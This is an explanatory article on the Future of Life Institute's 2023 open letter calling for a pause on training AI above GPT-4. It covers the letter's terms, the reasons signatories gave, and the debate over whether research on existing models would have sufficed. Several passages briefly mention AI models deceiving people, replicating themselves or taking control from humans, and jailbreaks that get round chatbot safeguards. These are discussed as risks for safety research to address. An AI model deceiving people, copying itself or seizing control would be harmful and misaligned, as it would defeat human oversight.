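# The 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter and the safety research it wanted to continue

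## What the letter would have stopped and what it would have continued

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter, dated 22 March 2023, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that has worked on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014. Its co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). In one sentence of the letter, referred to here as the refocusing sentence, FLI asked that AI research and development turn to improving existing systems, rather than stop altogether, and named eight qualities to improve. The leading laboratories did not pause. A year later, the Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote that the laboratories' "primary commitment" was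 to speed and competitive advantage.

FLI staff wrote the text. They consulted AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), dated 31 March. The other signatories saw the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of Fortune's report. FLI counted over 20,000 by mid-April and 27,565 in a PDF made on 5 May, and the letter's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave more than 30,000 on 31 March, which does not fit the April and May counts. FLI has acknowledged that people maliciously added false names in the first days, which may explain the gap.

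### How developers make a model, and what safety researchers do with it

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, about a week before the letter's date. Developers build such models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as a stage in which a neural network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on a very large number of specialised chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's run at 90 to 100 days. A model's training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and often use it as a rough measure of the model's power.

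Post-training comes next and needs far less compute. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or have people rate its answers and reward the model for the answers those people prefer. Fortune (2023) reported on 15 March that OpenAI had spent six months fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use. GPT-4 was then a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Capabilities research is work that enables AI systems to do more, whether or not it also makes them safer.

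Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reviews the branch that tries to work out the computational mechanisms behind a network's abilities. Alignment research tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend, for instance by changing the feedback that shapes its answers. Robustness is a system's ability to work reliably under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A robustness researcher might write prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards and then train the model to resist them.

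### The request, clause by clause

FLI wanted the pause to begin immediately and last "at least 6 months". The letter sets no maximum length and doesn't explicitly state what labs must show before training may resume. The closest it comes is a general principle, earlier in the text, that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

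Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments dated 12 April, described the request differently, as a call for labs to pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure safety. Unlike a six-month pause, a pause until labs meet a standard could last for years. A longer pause also leaves more room for a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up while large training runs are on hold and allows a sudden jump when they resume.

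The pause applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but the letter gives no measure of power. The brief's chart, which uses an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, shows GPT-4 with about eight times the training compute of the next-largest model, Minerva. By that estimate, every other developer could have scaled up about eightfold and stayed within the pause.

FLI also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but didn't explain in the letter how anyone would verify it. OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*), so outsiders could only estimate the threshold for the pause. In its April brief, FLI suggested that governments monitor computing at data centres and that chip firmware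 alert regulators to unauthorised large runs, but neither system existed.

If labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter does not specify which governments, how long they should wait, or whether their moratorium would also run for six months.

Labs and independent experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As precedent, FLI's footnote cites the OECD AI Principles, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That precedent is weaker than FLI's demand because it only limits how much risk may remain. FLI's wording applies the standard of proof from criminal trials to how sure everyone must be that a system is safe.

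FLI asked only for a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not for "a pause on AI development in general". A black-box model is one whose inner workings people cannot follow, and emergent capabilities are unpredicted abilities that appear during training. GPT-4 arguably fits that description too, but the letter would have left it in use.

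FLI next called for AI research and development to turn to "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" and improve eight qualities in them. Such systems were to become more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy and loyal. FLI did not address this request to anyone in particular or set a budget or deadline. The request was also much broader than the pause, because it covered all AI research and development, while only a few companies could train anything above GPT-4. FLI then listed measures for government, including new regulators, liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research.

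### The eight qualities

FLI defined none of the eight words in the letter, so their meaning has to come from common use and from FLI's other writing.

An accurate system gives true answers, but language models sometimes confidently state invented facts. Researchers call this hallucination, and OpenAI worked to reduce it in GPT-4 before release. Fortune quoted OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever as saying, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Greater accuracy also makes a model more capable, so the letter's call for refocusing did not exclude capabilities research.

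"Safe" is the broadest word on the list and overlaps with most of the others. A safe system does little harm, whether through its own failures or by obeying someone with bad intentions.

Making a model interpretable takes different work from making it transparent. A model is interpretable if people can understand its inner workings, including why it gave a certain answer, and achieving that takes research. Transparency often means that the developer discloses what data it used, how it built the model, and which safeguards the model has. If FLI meant this kind of transparency, OpenAI could have quickly made GPT-4 more transparent by publishing what it had held back.

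A robust system keeps working when conditions change or when someone attacks it. An aligned system does what people intend. Those people could be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can be one without the other, since a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal is robust but misaligned.

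"Trustworthy" also concerns evidence, because people can trust a system by mistake. A system is trustworthy if people have good grounds to rely on it. FLI's April brief connects trustworthiness to interpretability, on the reasoning that people can better judge whether to trust an output when they can see how the system arrived at it.

Loyal is the least familiar of the eight as a technical term, but it has a history at FLI. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts the user's interests first. This is modelled on the duty a doctor or lawyer owes a client. A shopping assistant that steers people towards products its maker profits from is disloyal, even if everything it says is accurate. Anthony Aguirre co-founded FLI, and three of the paper's four authors are among the letter's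 prominent signatories. FLI's April brief returned to the idea with the example of an assistant that quietly prefers one airline when booking flights. Loyalty can conflict with safety, and Aguirre and colleagues concede that bad actors would use a loyal assistant for bad ends.

### The FAQ and Sam Altman's complaint

On 31 March, nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed the request in its FAQ, writing that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research and development or on the use of systems already on the market. The pause would apply only to the "frontier runs" of "a very small pool of actors". FLI states in a disclaimer that the FAQ gives its own views and not necessarily those of the signatories.

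FLI also addressed what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It wrote that most researchers agree that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it gave no number for that threshold. Elsewhere on the same page, FLI described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", and size usually means the number of weights. Power, size and compute tend to rise together, but a developer can spend more compute on a smaller model by training it on more data.

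Training compute was a reasonable proxy in 2023 but has become a weaker one since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger initial training runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Lee calculated that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month.

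Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an MIT event by video on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also objected that an earlier version had wrongly described OpenAI as already training GPT-5. Fox News quoted him agreeing with "parts of the thrust", but he said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took these "other things" to mean plugins, which gave GPT-4 access to the internet and to other software.

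FLI had already partly answered the question of how to draw the line. It had named training compute as the measure two weeks before Altman spoke, and the April brief, which charted GPT-4's estimated compute, came out the day before he spoke. But FLI had not given a threshold, and it had no answer on plugins. Measuring the pause in compute makes the line clearer but doesn't address Altman's second objection, because a plugin needs no large training run.

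In May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, The Decoder reported. If so, OpenAI could have met the letter's central request without changing its plans, except that it would have had to let others verify the pause. Google, which was developing its Gemini models for release later that year, had more to stop. Altman had wanted more detail in the letter, but later in May he signed a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI that, Fortune (2023) remarked, hardly had more nuance.

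### What FLI wanted governments to fund

The refocusing sentence includes no figures. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied some in *Policymaking in the Pause*, where the sixth of seven recommendations is more public money for technical AI safety research in three areas. The first is alignment, which FLI describes as technical means of ensuring that AI systems learn and act in line with people's intentions and values. The second, robustness and assurance, covers design features that keep critical systems reliable in unexpected circumstances and let operators evaluate their performance. The third, explainability and interpretability, covers ways for opaque models to report the internal logic behind an output in terms people can understand. These areas correspond to three of the eight qualities listed in the letter. The brief also discusses loyalty, but as a matter for law and industry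 standards.

FLI argued for the money on the grounds that private companies under-invest in safety. It compared the nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers worldwide working specifically on making AI safe and aligned. Because this compares dollars with people, it does not show what share of spending went to safety. The estimate of 100 came from TIME magazine, and FLI called it a likely lower bound in a footnote. Another source gave a much higher number, which FLI distrusted because it included everyone employed at organisations that did some safety work.

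Experts in Britain and a US taskforce had called for national AI laboratories that would give researchers computing power, data and tools. FLI proposed that if governments built them, at least 25% of the resources should go to technical safety projects. This was the only firm number for the future in its brief. The laboratories did not yet exist, and the proposal placed no obligation on the companies that were to pause.

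### Five activities, sorted

FLI published no list of permitted activities, so any sorting of them is an interpretation of its wording. As the FAQ suggests, the cutoff can be set at GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses Epoch AI's figure for the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models for the small research model, and the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's most powerful model of 2023, for the larger commercial one.

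| Activity | Training compute | Reading of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Studying GPT-4's internals | Little or none | Continues |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4 | A small addition to a finished model | Probably continues |
| Training a small research model | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the line | Continues |
| Training a larger commercial model | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.4 times the line | Stops |
| Training an equally large model solely for safety research | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Stops |

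The refocusing sentence was meant to cover the first row. But only OpenAI held GPT-4's weights, and the letter did not require it to give other researchers access.

It is harder to tell whether the pause would have covered fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run is far too small to cross a compute threshold, and Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions of a model as separate models. But the letter refers to training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to be much better at programming could meet that description. The better reading is that the letter allowed fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is a main way of making an existing model more accurate or better aligned, and ruling it out would have blocked much of the work FLI wanted done. The letter still offers no way to tell fine-tuning for safety from fine-tuning for capability.

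The pause would not have applied to the small research model, which is much less powerful than GPT-4. Strictly speaking, though, the model is also not one of "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems", which FLI wanted people to work on.

The pause would have stopped a commercial model on the scale of Gemini Ultra by any of FLI's measures. For a model close to the GPT-4 limit, any ruling would have been a guess. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% above its estimate for GPT-4. It marks the GPT-4 estimate as low-precision, so no inspector could have defended a ruling based on that difference.

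Training a model for safety research would stop as well, because the letter makes no exemption based on purpose. The pause applies to training, so a promise never to release the model would not have helped. FLI ruled this out in the FAQ, where it wrote that nobody wins by launching "or even developing" such systems. Some researchers hold that safety work needs stronger models than existing ones, and for them this is the greatest loss in the table. The shared protocols or a government moratorium might have allowed such a project, but the letter does not provide for it. An exemption would also have been hard to police, since a lab could later decide to sell a model it had trained for study.

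## How signatories explained their support

Most signatories who explained their support talked about the speed of the industry, the risks and the need for regulation. They rarely discussed cases such as a large model meant purely for safety research, which the letter would also have stopped. Very few directly addressed the letter's sentence about refocusing research. One of the plainest endorsements of that sentence came from a commenter who refused to sign, writing under a copy of the Future of Life Institute letter on the forum LessWrong. The commenter broadly liked redirecting research towards qualities such as interpretability and alignment, but would not back the call for governments to step in.

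### Yoshua Bengio

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a blog post from soon after the letter came out, Yoshua Bengio rejected the idea that signatories wanted to stop AI altogether. He wrote that the letter "only talks about systems that are not yet developed" and that are more powerful than GPT-4.

He supported slowing down mainly because of competition between companies. ChatGPT's success had changed how they behaved, and he feared that they would rush out giant systems and abandon the transparency and open science they had developed over a decade. He probably would not have signed a year earlier. He did not think GPT-4 would become autonomous, and worried more about what malicious or careless people could do with it and its successors.

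Bengio wrote that the hope of companies listening was "slim", but that a public discussion was worth starting anyway. He answered the objection that six months was too short by comparing the pause to climate policy, where efforts have fallen short but each step still reduces future damage. The comparison gives a reason to try a pause, but not an estimate of how much six months would have achieved.

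Bengio's research priorities only partly matched FLI's. He wanted time to understand existing systems better, which fits well with the letter's call to refocus research. He also wanted more work from the social sciences and humanities, and public money for AI applied to health and climate change, partly because he thought such applications much less open to misuse than general systems like GPT-4. The letter would have allowed all of this, though FLI had asked people to improve today's most powerful systems rather than fund different ones.

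He came closer to the Future of Life Institute's wording in a statement at the front of its April policy brief. He called for a better understanding of "these very large systems", greater robustness, and better ways to audit them and verify that they are safe for the public. This is probably the closest any prominent signatory's statement came to a research programme for the pause.

Bengio, now scientific director of the AI safety organisation LawZero, has since moved his research towards a different kind of system. In an April interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), he argued that frontier development was on a dangerously shaky path and proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would make honesty and uncertainty central to how a powerful system works. He had told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution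 to the biggest risks. If Scientist AI needs very large training runs, a pause on the 2023 terms would stop those too.

### Stuart Russell, Peter Stone and Nell Watson

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom FLI had consulted on the text, told the World Economic Forum in an interview soon after signing that there was "a lot of misunderstanding about the letter" and that some people thought it banned AI research. He read the letter as saying that society had developed a powerful technology without the regulation to go with it, and needed to pause "the development and release of still more powerful models" while the rules caught up.

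Russell's version of the pause also covered releasing models, whereas the letter covers only training. Under the letter's terms, a lab that had already trained a model stronger than GPT-4 could still have released it. Russell's version would have kept that model in the lab, where researchers could presumably have continued studying it.

Russell also argued that the pause would protect research. In the April brief he wrote that Chernobyl had "decimated the global nuclear industry" as well as destroying lives, and that he did not want the same to happen to his own field. By this reasoning, researchers have a professional interest in stopping the most dangerous projects, even if some colleagues lose work in the short run. The argument depends on an accident being likely enough to justify the delay, and Russell did not estimate that likelihood.

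Russell had moved further from the language of pausing by the time FLI organised its later statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Decoder quoted him as saying that the statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Such a requirement sets no date for work to resume, and it lets developers do any research that would help them meet it.

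Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a more modest reason in the brief. He wanted people to get some experience with how existing models could be used and misused before anyone raced to build the next one. This kind of research on existing systems depends more on users and time than on laboratories.

In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Nell Watson, an AI ethicist and one of the first signatories, hoped the pause would allow the development of "new cryptographic, transparency and auditing technologies" to limit harm from AI and from people misusing it. Watson also thought the field was moving too fast for researchers to follow and burning them out, and that a pause could let them catch up.

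Watson doubted that a moratorium was workable, because less scrupulous developers would ignore it and independent engineers were already driving some of the progress. One example was Alpaca, a small model trained for a few hundred dollars in computing credits with the help of a much larger one. The proposed pause would not have covered Alpaca, which was far less powerful than GPT-4, so part of what worried Watson would have continued even if everyone had complied.

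### The MIT interviews

Bengio, Russell and Watson explained their support publicly. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), sought out less famous signatories. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (26%), and spoke to 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in a form.

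The students wrote the paper for a course, and it did not go through peer review. Their sample was small and self-selected, and the extra emails skewed it towards MIT. They acknowledge "unabashed sampling bias". They also put the number of signatures at over 50,000, far above any count FLI has given. However, every interviewee read and approved the way the paper presented them, so its accounts of their views are probably reliable. The study is good evidence of the range of reasons people had for signing, but not of how common each reason was among the tens of thousands who signed.

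Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. An anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

Some signatories had reasons other than wanting a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a race where slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to get regulators' attention. Others were mainly addressing the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with more awareness of the risks even if the moratorium failed. A signature is therefore weak evidence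 that the signatory wanted the pause, and even weaker evidence that they wanted research refocused on safety.

Participants' silence about research may be partly due to the questions they were asked. Struckman and Kupiec's two forms asked whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but not about redirecting work to existing systems. Participants could still have raised it in the open questions about what they wanted from the letter and what should come next. Several did complain about the problem that interpretability research tries to solve. Barry Bentley of the Cardiff School of Technologies, for instance, objected that nobody could scrutinise the internal reasoning of black-box systems.

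Three of the researchers disagreed about what should remain open to science. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), wanted strong regulation of industry but said "it should not inhibit research", which he called a quandary. He recalled that early in his career it was exciting when a system did something unexpected, but "we did things in the lab, and it wasn't a product". He also wanted more work on explainable AI, and was one of the few participants to name a line of research to pursue.

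Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT and spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, said he would be more comfortable if AI development happened only in a research context. He added that research and commercial development are hard to separate. He was also one of three participants who, with varying confidence, suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Struckman and Kupiec note that this would also severely slow academic work, so his two suggestions are in tension.

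James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

Suppose a university wanted to train a model larger than GPT-4, study it and never release it. Barto's principle would probably allow the project. Isola might accept it, though he would worry about where the model ended up. Koppel would refuse, because he sees the danger in building such a system, regardless of who builds it or why. The letter's pause would also rule it out, at least for six months. Yet all three signed, and Koppel described the aim as getting as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground". Perilli signed too, but he told the students that he did not want OpenAI to stop its work. He wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and training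 behind new models.

### Two defences from October 2023

Some people at FLI took the pause more literally. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued online that pause advocates had no clear policy and that nobody would defend the six-month version. He preferred responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a developer tests its models as they grow and commits to stop scaling if they become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle.

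Anthony Aguirre, whose Effective Altruism Forum profile lists him as a physics professor and FLI co-founder, explained his view in a reply there (*All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that the important things were for a pause to happen and for nobody to lift it until there was an "affirmative demonstration that the risk is lifted". He objected to presuming that the pause would be temporary, since it might prove impossible to make the next generation of systems safe. He also did not trust a company to judge its own readiness, because the competition that pushes it to scale would also push it to end its pause early. He thought developers should have to convince outside organisations before ending a pause.

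The argument about competition is good, and it applies to any purely voluntary commitment. Aguirre went further and wrote that this was what the FLI letter asked for. The letter's wording is looser, since it doesn't make the end of the pause depend on a demonstration. Someone who signed for a six-month break could reasonably say they had not agreed to Aguirre's version.

The other defence came from jaan, an Alignment Forum user who is probably FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *All of jaan's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he was "very much willing to defend" a pause of at least six months. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months it should last and when it would end. Jaan conceded that the criteria for ending it might well resemble RSPs, but he wanted a moratorium on scaling until there were versions that most countries could accept.

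Their disagreement was partly about what to do in the meantime. Jaan shared Hubinger's intuition that the next generation of language models was unlikely to threaten human existence, but he did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths. That estimate depends on the 1%, which is a limit on his confidence and not a measurement.

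In their comments, neither of the letter's two defenders discussed what researchers should do during a pause. Hubinger, a critic of pause advocacy, had been more specific. Under his plan, labs whose models might be capable of taking over would have to stop scaling until they understood those models well enough to show that the models were safe, which would push resources into interpretability.

In a later interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025), Aguirre said that FLI still wanted a pause on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It also wanted licences for frontier systems, with safety requirements that grew with a system's power and fell to roughly zero for very lightweight or narrow ones, which would leave most academic AI research alone. He said superintelligence should wait for something like provable guarantees of safety,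 which nobody can yet give. Max Tegmark, Bengio and others were working towards such guarantees, he said, but he thought it an open question whether the problem could be solved even in principle. He compared controlling superintelligence to ten kindergartners trying to control a corporate chief executive.

In June 2026, Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves and urged companies to consider slowing down. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed the growing recognition that "a pause or slowdown in certain developmental pathways" was crucial. The pause proposed in 2023 depended on how powerful a system was, whereas a pause on self-improvement could allow a large training run and forbid a smaller experiment in which AI designed its own successor.

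### Six months without a pause

When Aguirre and jaan wrote their comments, the six months had already passed without a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had conceded on 30 May, in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". FLI thought competition had, if anything, intensified.

On 21 September, a day before the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) collected statements from prominent signatories. Aguirre accused AI companies of "recklessly rushing" ahead and said that society still lacked a steering wheel and brakes. Most of the others wrote about public opinion and governments. Bengio said that growing alarm about unregulated development was the correct reaction, and he praised lawmakers' openness to dialogue. In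 the spring he had hoped to start a discussion, and the letter had done that fairly well.

Russell wrote that humanity had spent the years before the letter as if answering an alien civilisation's warning with an out-of-office reply, and that governments had now returned to the office and read the email. Tallinn said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people would respond. He said the strength of public concern had astonished him, but he did not mention that no pause had happened.

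Only Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of language models, reviewed what had happened to the systems themselves. He wrote that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data, or to revealing enough about its models' designs for others to reduce the risks. He added that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up, or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. He did not mention the refocusing sentence, but his complaints match several of its eight qualities, including accuracy and transparency. Companies had been free to work on all of these problems while they trained larger models. Stopping models making things up was a hard research problem that six more months might not have solved, but companies could have disclosed their training data without a breakthrough or a pause.

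## Whether research on existing models would have been enough

Asking researchers to work on existing systems makes sense only if they can still learn a lot from those systems. FLI didn't argue this in its letter, but the argument appeared in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence the week the letter was released.

The post's author thought that most AI research couldn't be slowed down by decree because it is scattered across companies, universities, non-profits and the internet. Training much larger language models was the exception. If developers agreed to hold off on that, researchers would have more time for alignment work "on the models we have", which could make it less likely that a misaligned AI would eventually seize control from people.

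People had speculated about alignment for decades, but by 2023 they had models powerful enough for useful experiments. Researchers could try to understand these models, change their behaviour, measure their abilities and detect when the models were deceptive. The author called this "an obvious golden age for alignment work" and expected a lot of progress within five years.

Five years is ten times as long as the six-month pause FLI asked for, which the author doubted would help much: "By itself, taking a few months off doesn't gain us much". The author therefore supports the letter's choice of what to pause more firmly than the length of the pause.

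### Belrose's reply

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make alignment research worse. Her essay appeared that September, as the letter's six months were running out, in an online debate about whether governments should impose a moratorium. She was therefore arguing against more than FLI's letter, and much of her argument concerns pauses lasting years.

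Belrose argued that almost nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so developers have to watch what it does, choose a correction and try again. She thought a pause would break this feedback loop, because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. She believed developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", and found it hard to imagine how it could be much more aligned. If so, researchers had little left to fix by experimenting on it.

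One objection is that users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Belrose counted these as failures of robustness rather than alignment, since a well-meaning human assistant can also be tricked. She also thought that too much resistance to manipulation could backfire if it led an AI to treat its users as adversaries. FLI had asked for both robust and aligned systems, so Belrose was disputing the value of some of that work as well as how much was left to do.

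Belrose's evidence for what happens without feedback came from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on. By her account, they spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and produced little of use and several misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would become accepted because no experiment could refute them.

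She added that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful, so alignment research might not flourish while capabilities research was paused. This argument is stronger against a general moratorium than against FLI's letter, which probably would have let labs keep fine-tuning GPT-4.

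### Was GPT-4 used up?

Several commenters under Belrose's essay thought researchers could still learn a lot from GPT-4. Chris Leong wrote that there was "no shortage of empirical experiments" to run at its level. Greg Colbourn guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Belrose replied to Leong that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, only research of "considerably lower quality". This was a large concession, because her essay had suggested that ideas would go largely untested. The remaining disagreement is about how much worse the experiments would be.

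Zach Furman questioned the comparison with the years before GPT-3. Earlier researchers had to guess what kind of system would lead to general AI. By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, the method behind GPT-4, and the field had already turned to experiments. If future systems also use deep learning, Furman argued, it is hard to believe that nothing learned from existing models would apply to them.

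Tom McGrath, who had studied the inner workings of the game-playing system AlphaZero, sided more with Belrose. He valued one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018, because good models had made experiments possible. That is a reason to want good models to study, but researchers already had GPT-4, so it doesn't show that they needed a stronger one.

Steven Byrnes, who was himself weakly against a pause, objected to another of Belrose's claims, that neural networks are "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. He compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Belrose answered that developers can use training to change a network's behaviour without understanding how the network works. That is true, but it also means that a lab can have a well-behaved model and little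 idea of why it behaves well. Much of the interpretability work FLI wanted would then still need to be done.

Rafael Harth raised the possibility that advanced AI could be dangerous for reasons that current systems don't exhibit, which is a harder problem for everyone. Experiments on GPT-4 couldn't reveal such a danger, and building a system that could reveal it might be the dangerous step. McGrath suggested looking for early signs, such as clumsy, detectable deception that might appear before the skilled kind. Joe Collman wanted researchers to gather evidence in slower and safer ways, and thought they were taking the easiest route by going straight to frontier models. Both proposals fit the letter fairly well, at least while there are still early signs to find.

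Jack Malde accepted that alignment research would suffer in a pause, but pointed out that the systems this research was meant to control would stop advancing too. Governments could use the time to write rules. He therefore thought a pause could be worthwhile even if Belrose was right about research.

Belrose's own view also rested mainly on concerns other than research. In a reply to the policy researcher David Manheim, she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny under a successfully enforced global pause at roughly 30–40%. Her main concern was therefore tyranny, followed by sudden jumps in capability. The effect on alignment research came last, and she allowed that it might be positive.

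### Stopping later

Some people who disliked an immediate pause wanted a conditional one, much like Hubinger's responsible scaling policies, that would begin only when tests showed danger. The trigger might be a model that could complete most of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

A later pause would appeal to safety researchers mainly because they could spend it studying stronger models. It might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. And it should be easier to agree on, because companies whose models were still harmless would not have to do anything.

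The Planned Obsolescence post combined a version of this view with the case for stopping at once. It argued that the most important time to pause would be when the next model could make humans obsolete, and it favoured regular outside audits for dangerous abilities over a one-off pause. It described an early pause as valuable mainly as preparation, if it helped people learn to recognise that point and stop there.

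In a comment under Belrose's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman compared two possible caps on training compute. He supposed that truly powerful AI would arrive in 2030 through a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. He argued that a cap of 10²³ FLOP, well below GPT-4's training compute, would invite evasion and let other countries overtake. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would still delay powerful AI and probably avoid those problems. It would also let researchers study models trained with nearly 500 times GPT-4's compute.

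Nobody knows how much training compute would make a model dangerous. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁸ is too high. Stein-Perlman acknowledged this uncertainty and suggested a cap that started at about 10²⁶ and doubled every year, which would at least limit the size of a mistake. Testing models for dangerous abilities avoids having to guess a number, but it depends on the tests detecting those abilities. Laws and treaties also take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a warning before they start may not finish in time.

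A weakness of the letter's pause was that it would have stopped labs well before most people saw an immediate danger, with no exception for larger models trained purely for study.

### Hardware overhang

Belrose's second objection was hardware overhang, since chip companies could have kept improving their products during a pause. Belrose extrapolated from the trend between 2006 and 2021, when the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

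If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could make the whole jump in a single step. Safety researchers would face a much stronger system without having studied any of the systems in between. Belrose attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps like this, so for her the overhang was worse than a few wasted years of research.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign the letter and illustrated the same problem with a hypothetical ten-year moratorium. His remarks appear in chapter 18 of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), in a passage quoted on LessWrong in *williamkiely's shortform*. Hassabis said that chips and data centres would keep improving during the ten years, and that by the end the "proverbial programming prodigy in his parents' garage" would own a home computer as powerful as a data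 centre. Safety would then depend on "random actors" rather than on the few leading developers of 2023, who all knew each other.

Hassabis was worried about how many people could build dangerous AI, while Belrose was worried about how suddenly it would improve. Hassabis's example of a teenager in a garage rivalling Google after a decade is exaggerated, though. At Belrose's rate, the same money would buy a home computer about 16 times as powerful after ten years, which would still be far less powerful than a data centre. Researchers could keep developing better training methods during the pause, but these would close only some of the gap.

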